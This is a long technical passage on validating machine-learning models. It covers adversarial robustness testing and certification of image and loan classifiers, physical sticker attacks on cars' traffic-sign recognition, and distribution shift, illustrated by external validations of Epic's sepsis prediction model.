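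Several comparisons expose these faults, and most need only a few extra runs:

| What the tester sees | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One large step does more damage than many small ones | Steps too short, or a gradient that misleads | Lengthen the steps and try another loss |
| An attack that sees only outputs beats a gradient attack | The gradient carries little information | Put a smooth substitute in place of the part that blocks it |
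| Inputs altered to fool a different model work better than a direct attack | The same | The same |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | The search has not finished | Continue until the figure levels off |
| Accuracy stays well above zero when changes can be of any size | The attack does not work | Repair it before reporting anything |

The last row holds because a tester who can change an input without limit can turn it into one from another class. For loan applications, this means the tester must also be allowed to change the fields that are normally fixed. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of these checks, including a comparison of white-box and black-box results with a threshold of 0.15 for the difference. Automatic checks are useful for screening, but passing them does not prove that the attack was strong.

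In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Two years later Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry got around all thirteen defences they tested from leading machine learning conferences.

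The second result is more worrying for a validator, because the inventors of those thirteen defences knew about the earlier failures and had tried adaptive attacks on their own work. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different kinds of defence, so the fact that all of them failed doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But it is good evidence that a developer's own attack is not enough, and a reason to give the adaptive stage to someone who gains nothing if the defence survives.

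### The best scores on record

RobustBench tries to avoid such false results by restricting what it accepts. A defence must in general have non-zero gradients, must give the same output for the same input every time, and must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Croce and colleagues say that defences outside these limits often only make gradient attacks harder. They also invite adaptive attacks on listed models, since developers could otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues want to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

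Most entries concern CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "ship". The standard budget lets each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by 8. In May 2026 the leaderboard had these figures:

| CIFAR-10 model | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 8/255 for each value | 94.78% | 0.00% |
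| Best entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 for each value | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best entry, by Wang and colleagues (2023) | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |

Results are lower on harder images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the results of all 30 defended models that RobustBench listed for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their mean clean accuracy was 73.12%, and their mean robust accuracy was 46.69% with half the attack budget, 4/255. Quotations from the leaderboard should include the date of the copy. Bunzel credits a CIFAR-10 model called MeanSparse with 75.28%, which would put it first, but the May 2026 copy lists it second with 73.10%.

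A robust accuracy figure means very little without the attack's perturbation budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one training method gave a robust accuracy against AutoAttack of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is barely better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

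Even a perfect model might not reach 100% at the standard budget. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so human accuracy levelled off near 90%. The human study was small, but it fits the trend in their experiments, which predicts that model accuracy will level off at about 90% as models and datasets grow. On that estimate, the best entry, at about 74%, is about 16 points below human accuracy.

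There is only indirect evidence on whether researchers test better now than they did in 2018. Many papers from the past two years use AutoAttack, which gives readers a common measure that Athalye and colleagues did not have. Some papers still take shortcuts, though the better ones disclose them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested on a quarter of the images, left out one of AutoAttack's four components because it had little effect on the models tested, and warned that its figures were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. Rivas and Frank ran PGD from a single random start and stated that their results are not certificates of robustness.

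Bunzel argues that papers on defended models almost never report the accuracy of a comparable undefended model, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost in exchange for robustness. He estimates an average loss of 7.59 points across 96 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with the 8/255 budget. For many of them, he had to use the undefended accuracy of a related design because nobody had published a figure for the same design.

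In May 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry was from 2024 and scored less than 3 points higher than the best entry from 2023. This could mean that honest testing has slowed progress, or that researchers have moved on to other problems and submit fewer models.

### Attacks on loan applications and other tables

AutoAttack is a poor fit for the lender because it ignores the rules that a valid application must follow. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) offers the nearest equivalent for tabular data, a benchmark of more than 200 neural network models on five tasks. It uses the Constrained Adaptive Attack, which combines two searches. The first is a form of PGD that adds a penalty for breaking the rules between fields and then repairs the violations it can. The second is a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates a population of altered records, favouring those that fool the model,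 differ little from the originals and obey the rules.

One of the tasks is to predict whether a borrower will repay, using records from Lending Club, an American lending company. Simonetto and colleagues treated the 19 fields under the company's control as fixed and attacked only loans that should be refused, which is also what the invented lender needs to test. With ordinary training, five kinds of neural network had clean accuracies between 66.4% and 69.5%. Under attack, the model with the best clean accuracy, which would have been chosen on ordinary test scores, fell from 69.5% to 7.9%. Another fell to zero, while the one with the worst clean accuracy still had an accuracy of 53.6%.

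These figures appear to cover only the loans that deserved refusal, even in the clean column. One badly trained model in the same results has a clean accuracy of 0%. A model that approves everybody would score 0% on such loans, but 80% on a mixture in which 80% of borrowers repaid. The attacker is also far stronger than the one in the lender's specification. The genetic search alone creates 100 new candidates in each of 100 rounds, or about 10,000 trial applications for every real one, and it uses the model's score throughout. The hypothetical attacker in the specification gets 150 applications a month and sees only "approved" or "refused".

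The way a test treats invalid records can reverse its conclusion. Simonetto and colleagues count an altered record that breaks a rule as a failed attack, because the system would reject it. An attack that ignores the rules mostly produces such records, so the model appears robust even though it has been tested on few valid records. Among models with ordinary training, they found no relation between robustness against attacks that ignored the rules and robustness against attacks that followed them. A validator who receives a robustness figure for a tabular model should ask what share of the altered records were valid.

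One result in the benchmark needs the checks in the table above. On malware detection, all five kinds of network kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under attack without any defence. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the models are robust, but they also call the data, which have 24,222 fields, challenging to attack, so the search may have been too weak. Accuracy that fell towards zero as the budget grew would settle whether it was. They ran a test of that kind on web addresses used for phishing, raising the gradient steps from 10 to 100 and the search rounds from 100 to 1,000. The best-defended models held up against the longer search, which makes those results easier to trust.

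The benchmark covers only neural networks, although Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that tree-based models often do better on tabular data. A lender with a tree-based model would have to use the genetic search or another method that needs no gradient. Simple models are vulnerable too. When Rivas and Frank attacked a logistic regression, a linear model much like the hand-worked loan score, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 76.45% to 64.12% at a budget of 0.3. They changed six numerical fields, including a census weighting figure that no applicant supplies, and describe their work as a study of mechanism rather than of realistic attacks.

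### Attacks on cars that people can buy

An attack on a physical object has to work despite printing, changing light and a moving camera, and the product containing the model may process the model's outputs before they are used. Researchers have attacked sign recognition in real cars since at least 2019, when *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind. Later tests of sticker and poster attacks on commercial cars each involved a single car model.

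Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) presented a wider test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that put stickers on a sign to hide it from the camera. The manufacturers do not publish their models, so the team computed each sticker using two public models and relied on it to fool the cars as well, an approach called a transfer attack.

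The team ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 miles an hour. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one car did both), which made five combinations of car and sign. Testing these with three attacks and two public models gave 30 set-ups, and the team drove each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

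The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 set-ups. In the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car, they worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. One of the two successful attacks had a success rate of only 18.9% in its own paper, so results on research models overstated the success of some attacks on cars and understated that of others.

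Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is a major reason for the low rate. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars still had it in memory when it had been out of sight for a minute, and cleared it only once they had driven past its position. A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to be detected only once. If an attack works half the time in each of five stretches of road, it hides a real sign with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and makes a fake one appear with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Using this method, the team recalculated the success rate of one hiding attack, by an attacker with full knowledge of the model, as 6.6% instead of 56.8%.

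The road tests only partly support this explanation. All six attacks on the one car that did not remember signs failed, and both successful attacks were on a car that did, so something else about the models must also matter. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next, but in the road tests every set-up worked either all three times or never.

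Three runs is also a small sample. An attack that fails three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence, although the pooled result from 90 runs is much more reliable. The team explains that the light would have changed if they had taken the time to do more runs. They estimate that the findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

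The 6.67% figure applies to stickers designed for other models, so it doesn't measure the cars' general vulnerability to attack. An attacker who obtained a car's own model could succeed more often. The road tests also left out fake signs, which a car's memory makes easier to use. For one published method, Wang and colleagues calculated a transfer success rate of 64.2% for making a false stop sign appear and 12.4% for hiding a real one.

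## Proving that small input changes cannot alter a prediction

A certificate proves that no allowed change to a particular input alters the model's prediction. A failed attack cannot prove this, because a better attack might succeed. For the loan score worked out by hand, the certificate is that changing each field by less than 0.257 cannot overturn the good applicant's approval. Certificates for neural networks are harder to obtain and often cover smaller changes than the network can actually withstand.

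Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right and for which the tester has a certificate at the stated budget. Some inputs are safe although nobody can prove it, and some that survive an attack would fall to a stronger one, so the truth lies in between:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The bounds are sometimes close together. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs, allowing each colour value to change by up to 2/255. Their verifier, a program that searches for proofs, certified 65.08% of the images, and 68.39% survived AutoAttack, which leaves about 3 images in 100 undecided.

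The bounds were very far apart for another network of the same design, which was trained on attacked images. It classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten, despite spending up to 1,000 seconds on each. Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at roughly zero, although ten failures in ten are compatible with a rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. This network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness and certifiability as independent for this reason. A linear model can have the opposite problem, with certificates that are exact but tiny because its inputs lie close to the decision threshold.

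*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy that exact verification could certify. Testers can save time by attacking the model first and running the verifier only on inputs where the attack fails. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, use both upper and lower bounds on robustness to compare groups of people.

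### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works for any classifier, whatever its internal design. The method builds a new classifier that makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often. The noise in every field or pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

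To certify one input, the tester does the following:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Calculate from the count a lower bound p on the true probability of a vote for A, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because A may have led the first hundred votes by luck. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the point z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a point. With σ = 0.5, a p of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and a p of 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The radius is a straight-line distance. In an image whose colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to change one value from 0 to 1 or a thousand values by 8/255 each.

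When an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The new cloud still overlaps much of the old one, which limits how much the vote can change. In the worst case, all the copies that vote against A lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. The probability of a vote for A then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 lowers it to 0.75, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to one half, where A can lose.

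Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote alone cannot certify a larger radius, because a classifier with a flat boundary at exactly the certified radius could have produced the same vote. A linear model has such a boundary. The good loan applicant is a straight-line distance of 0.9 / √(2² + 1² + 0.5²) = 0.39 from refusal. With σ = 0.5, about 78.4% of noisy copies would be approved, which gives a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.784), also 0.39.

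Even a unanimous vote certifies only a finite radius, because a finite number of votes cannot prove that p equals 1. The probability that all n votes go to A is pⁿ. Setting this equal to the permitted error of 0.001 gives a lower bound on p of 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 unanimous votes, the bound is 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 1.91 when σ = 0.5. A million votes would extend the radius only to 2.17.

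Collecting the votes is slow. Certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image, or about 42 hours for a test set of 10,000, and 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. Predicting without certifying is much faster. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. The certificate does not apply to the original network, so an operator has to deploy the voting classifier. Each certificate also has a permitted chance of error, so as many as ten in 10,000 could be expected to be wrong.

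More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. With σ = 0.25, the voting classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it had a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3, but labelled only 44% of photographs correctly.

Newer methods report better figures, which can be checked quickly against the limit on unanimous votes. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, and 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25. Under the formula above, certifying a radius of 2 with that σ would take about 10 quadrillion unanimous votes per image. The CIFAR-10 figure must therefore rest on a different kind of proof or be wrong, and a validator should find out which before relying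 on it.

### Interval bounds and exact verification

Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with the range it may take, from x − ε to x + ε, then calculates the range of each unit, layer by layer, through to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

Interval propagation is fast, but the ranges it computes are too wide, and the error grows with each additional layer. For example, a tiny network might take only an applicant's standardised income, which is 1 and may move by 0.3 either way. One unit computes a = 2 × income and another computes b = income. The score is a − b − 0.5, and the lender approves above 0. This simplifies to income − 0.5, so the score never falls below 0.2 and the approval is safe. Interval propagation combines the lowest a, 1.4,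 with the highest b, 1.3, and gets a minimum score of −0.4. It cannot certify the approval because it does not account for both units depending on the same income. It can certify changes of only up to about 0.167, while the true limit is 0.5.

Exact, or "complete", verification removes the error by splitting the problem into cases. Most of the networks it handles use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Each case fixes which units pass their values on, which makes the network linear and the worst change easy to find. But every unit that could be in either state doubles the number of cases, so 30 such units produce more than a billion. Modern verifiers first compute bounds that are quick to obtain, then split only the cases that the bounds don't settle. The problem is still NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues explain, which means that no known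 method avoids explosive growth in running time on the hardest networks. A run ends with a proof, a harmful change or an expired time limit. A test report should count the expired runs separately, because those inputs may be safe.

Developers can make proofs easier through certified training, which penalises a network whenever the interval bound allows a wrong answer. This trains the network to keep the ranges narrow, but lowers clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues list a network trained purely on interval bounds with 67.49% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy at 2/255. Their own network reached 79.21% and 65.08% by combining those bounds with attacked images. Tighter bounds tend to work less well for training than loose intervals. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation, that tighter bounds make the training objective change abruptly and so harder to optimise.

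A developer can also build the guarantee into the network's design. If a network can never amplify a change to its input by more than a factor L, called its Lipschitz constant, then for straight-line distances

certified radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (L√2)

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is 0.35, and calculating it takes a single ordinary prediction. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a safe value of L for the whole network, but that value is usually too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that can each double a change give an L of 1,024. Designers therefore restrict every layer to a constant of 1 and train the network to give the correct answer a large lead. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with billions of parameters. The approach does not work for the attention layers used in language models, because they have no finite Lipschitz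 constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network that uses attention layers) with certificates as large as those of other image networks.

### Certified results on CIFAR-10

The table sets certified results from Melis and colleagues beside the best attack-tested model on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard. Budgets are per colour value.

| Model | Budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
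|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network by Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Network by Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network | 8/255 | 54.84% | Not given | 40.39% |
| Best attack-tested entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Not given |

At a budget of 8/255, the best certified figure is 33 points below the best attack-tested one. The gap shows how much performance a developer currently gives up for a proof. It does not measure how much attacks overstate robustness, because the two figures come from different models. SortNet labels fewer images correctly without any attack than the leading attack-tested model does under AutoAttack. Someone who prefers SortNet has to think a future attack could plausibly lower the leading model's figure by another 33 points. *Learning Better Certified Models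 from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also reports that Lipschitz-based networks lead at this budget.

Rankings also depend on the radius. *LipNeXt* compares two earlier networks, BRONet and AOL, on CIFAR-10 using straight-line distances. BRONet leads 70.6% to 64.0% at a radius of 36/255, but AOL leads 49.0% to 42.5% at 108/255.

A certificate for one kind of budget also guarantees little about another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that BRONet's accuracy fell to 21.0% under attacks that changed every colour value by up to 8/255. This does not contradict the certificate, which covers only changes within a straight-line distance of 36/255. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or 443/255, about twelve times the certified radius.

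### When a certificate is worth its cost

Proofs are most useful for small models with few inputs and a perturbation budget, ε, that has a physical meaning. A controller that reads five sensors is a good candidate, because the tolerances on the sensors' data sheets set ε.

The lender's model can also be checked by trying every allowed change, because the specification lets an attacker change only four of the thirty fields. This would be infeasible if all thirty could change. Suppose the form accepts multiples of $100. An applicant who earns $30,000 can declare 31 different incomes within the 10% limit. Combined with 191 loan amounts from $1,000 to $20,000, 5 terms and 8 purposes, that makes 236,840 possible applications, which a small model can score in seconds. If the model refuses them all, the lender has an exact certificate for that refusal. The method also works for decision trees.

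Randomised smoothing would be a poor choice for the lender. It would add noise to missed payments, which the attacker cannot change. A radius of 0.64 would also be too small to cover a switch of loan purpose, which moves the input a distance of 1.41.

Certificates for images can be just as remote from real use. The 2026 paper on hybrid convolutions gives a certified accuracy of 61.9% on chest X-rays at a radius of 0.5. Brightening every pixel of a 224-by-224 greyscale image by 1/255, which no radiologist would notice, moves the image by 0.88, more than that radius. A hospital worried about a new scanner would learn more from testing the model on that scanner's images.

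The proof also has to match the program that runs. Mathematicians usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies that difference. The certifying software can also contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a certifier that is itself formally verified, but it takes hours to compute tight bounds for a CIFAR-10 network. These precautions make sense when an error could kill someone, but rarely for lower-stakes uses such as spam filtering.

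A certificate does not show that a prediction is correct. For example, a model that refuses every applicant would have an unlimited certified radius for every decision. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but it relies on the test labels, so a wrong prediction still counts if it matches a wrong label. In live use there is no label, and the attacker has altered the application before it arrives. A radius of 0.64 around the received version then means that the original would have received the same decision, as long as the attacker moved it by less than 0.64. If the attacker moved it further, the certified decision may be a fraudulent approval.

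Distribution shift does not invalidate proofs for individual inputs, but it can lower the share of decisions that are both correct and certified. If the lender begins to receive applications from people in new kinds of work, a certificate for any one of those applications is as valid as before. The lender can only find out whether that share has fallen by testing the model on the new applications.

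## Testing against ordinary changes in the data

To measure a model's error under distribution shift, a tester needs cases from the new conditions. Those cases may not exist before release. If they don't, the tester has to find past data that resemble the future, use data from somewhere else, or alter existing data to imitate a change.

### Four kinds of change

Let x stand for what the model receives about a case and y for the true outcome. Ordinary changes fall into four kinds:

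| What changes | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The mix of x changes, but cases with the same x turn out as before | The lender starts to receive applications from delivery riders, who earn by the job |
| Base rate | y becomes more or less common, but cases with the same outcome look as before | A hospital sees more infections in winter |
| Relation between input and outcome | The same x now leads to a different y | A new law lets people pause their student loans, so large debts no longer predict missed payments as well |
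| Equipment or recording practice | The same person now produces a different x | A credit bureau counts a payment as missed after 15 days instead of 30 |

Several kinds of change can happen at once. A recession changes who applies for loans, how many applicants can repay, and how secure a given job is.

The data a tester needs depends on the kind of change. A tester can detect changed inputs from a sample of new applications, before anyone knows which applicants will repay. If the relation between inputs and repayment has changed, the tester needs repayment outcomes to detect it, so the lender may not find out until after release.

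Papers don't name these changes consistently. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in base rates. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses the same term for a change in the proportions of places, periods or groups of people in the data. Readers of a validation report should check which meaning it uses.

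### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a test for a disease has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is another name for the true positive rate, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears. For every 1,000 people tested, the results are:

| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people who set off an alarm | 160 of 200 | 40 of 50 |
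| Healthy people who set off an alarm | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Alarms that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89.5% |

As with the spam filter, a lower base rate means that fewer alarms are right, although the test itself is unchanged. Accuracy rises slightly because healthy people are easier to classify and there are more of them. With base rate π, the share of alarms that are right is

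sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

A tester can therefore predict the effect of a new base rate without collecting new cases, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the model gives each person a risk, the tester can correct the risk by multiplying that person's odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. If the base rate falls from 20% to 5%, a risk of 50% becomes about 17%. The correction fails if the new patients also have milder or more complicated disease, because sensitivity then changes.

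Differences in base rates can also make the worse of two test results look better. *Predictive model for daily risk alerts in sepsis patients in the ICU* reports two external tests of a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. The model's accuracy was about 81.8% at a hospital where 350 of 417 patients survived, and 76.56% on a second dataset where 877 survived and 1,192 died. Predicting survival for everyone at the first hospital would have been 83.9% accurate, which is better than the model, while predicting death for everyone in the second dataset would have been 57.6% accurate, which is well below the model.

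The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids this problem. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The intensive care model had an AUC of 0.73 at the first hospital and 0.84 on the second dataset, even though its accuracy was higher at the first hospital.

### Splitting data by time and place

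A random split hides distribution shift because it puts cases from the same months and places into both the training and the test data. A lender with records from 2021 to 2025 should train on the earlier years and test on the last. The newest loans have had little time to default, so the lender has to label the loans from every year by the same rule, such as three missed payments in the first twelve months. A group of hospitals should hold back whole hospitals for testing instead of a sample of patients from each.

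Koh and colleagues built a benchmark of ten datasets split in such ways. These are four of their results for models with ordinary training:

| Task | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | 93.2% at the training hospitals | 70.3% at a new hospital |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | 63.3% when training included the new regions | 49.6% when it did not |
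| Recognising toxic comments | 92.2% on average | 56.0% for the worst-served demographic group |
| Completing computer code | 75.4% on projects like those in training | 67.9% on new projects |

The wheat comparison is the most careful of these. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to separate, so a low score in a new region might only mean that its photographs are difficult. Koh and colleagues therefore tested two models on the same photographs from the new regions, one trained partly on other photographs from those regions and one trained without any. The gap of 13.7 points between them comes from the shift, not from harder photographs. The tumour comparison does not separate the two causes, because its two scores come from different hospitals' images.

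A lender entering a new region may find that its model is 88% accurate there instead of 95%. To find out why, it should train a second model on data that includes some of the region's loans, then test both models on the rest of those loans. If the second model also scores 88%, the region's loans are harder to predict, and more training data of the same kind will not help much.

These drops don't show how often shift causes harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell. They examined others on which it did not fall much, including data for object recognition by self-driving cars in different locations.

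### A sepsis model outside its developer's data

External validation means testing a finished model on data from places or periods that its builders did not use. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can be fatal. Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

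*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

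At the hospital's alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. It raised alerts on 18% of hospitalisations, or about 6,900, and only 12% of those alerts were right. It missed about 1,700 of the 2,552 cases.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Those patients were 7% of the sepsis cases, a percentage the researchers had cited as evidence that the model added little.

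The argument about thresholds is weak. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and Fierce Healthcare describes it as the one Michigan used. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but could not have caught more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The argument about tuning is stronger, because a model adjusted to Michigan's own patients might have ranked them better.

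The two sides also counted sepsis differently. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted Epic's analysis but objected to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis but not when it began, so a test based on them may count warnings that came after treatment had started as successes. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change of definition. Applying both definitions to the same patients would separate the two effects.

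This problem is common in medicine. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, lists the case definition among the dataset features that strongly influence a sepsis model's measured performance. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* tested a model for general practitioners on patients from two Dutch hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.80 to 0.84 at one hospital, depending on the version, and 0.70 at the other, but the hospitals' data used different editions of the sepsis criteria.

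At the first Dutch hospital, 1.4 to 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as the model predicted. The AUC cannot reveal this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. An external validation should therefore also check calibration, meaning whether about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the condition.

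### What later studies of the sepsis model found

Results from the first version of Epic's sepsis model varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. That comparison covered nine hospitals and, according to Michigan Medicine, more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022.

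Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses decision trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. The largest independent test of it appeared in February 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, collected the scores it produced in live use during 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They compared the systems at whatever threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases:

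| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among patients in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

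The second version did better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, were also much closer to the independent results than its figures for the first version had been.

A hospital cannot copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model performed worst at the two sites that consisted only of large specialist hospitals, where patients had more complex illnesses.

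The last row of the table also affects how well the model appears to perform. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count has not come back, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. Those patients still had no reliable warning. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases and 54% of Emory's.

The patient-level figures also overstate how useful the alerts would seem on a ward, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 24 to 69 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within four hours.

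All four sites had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, so the study cannot show how it performs without local tuning. Doctors also saw the model's alerts, which might have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate. The share of patients with sepsis did not rise after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. Shadow deployment, in which staff do not see the outputs, would have avoided it, but the sites could not do that because they relied on the alerts for patient care.

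As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Corruptions at measured strengths

Testers who lack data from the conditions that worry them can imitate those conditions by altering ordinary test cases. ImageNet-C does this for photographs, using faults such as pixelation and simulated snow at five strengths. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, at the highest strength. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on clean photographs, 60.7% after changes in brightness, 19.7% after pixelation and 9.1% after changes in contrast. A single average would hide these differences, so a test report should give a result for each fault and strength.

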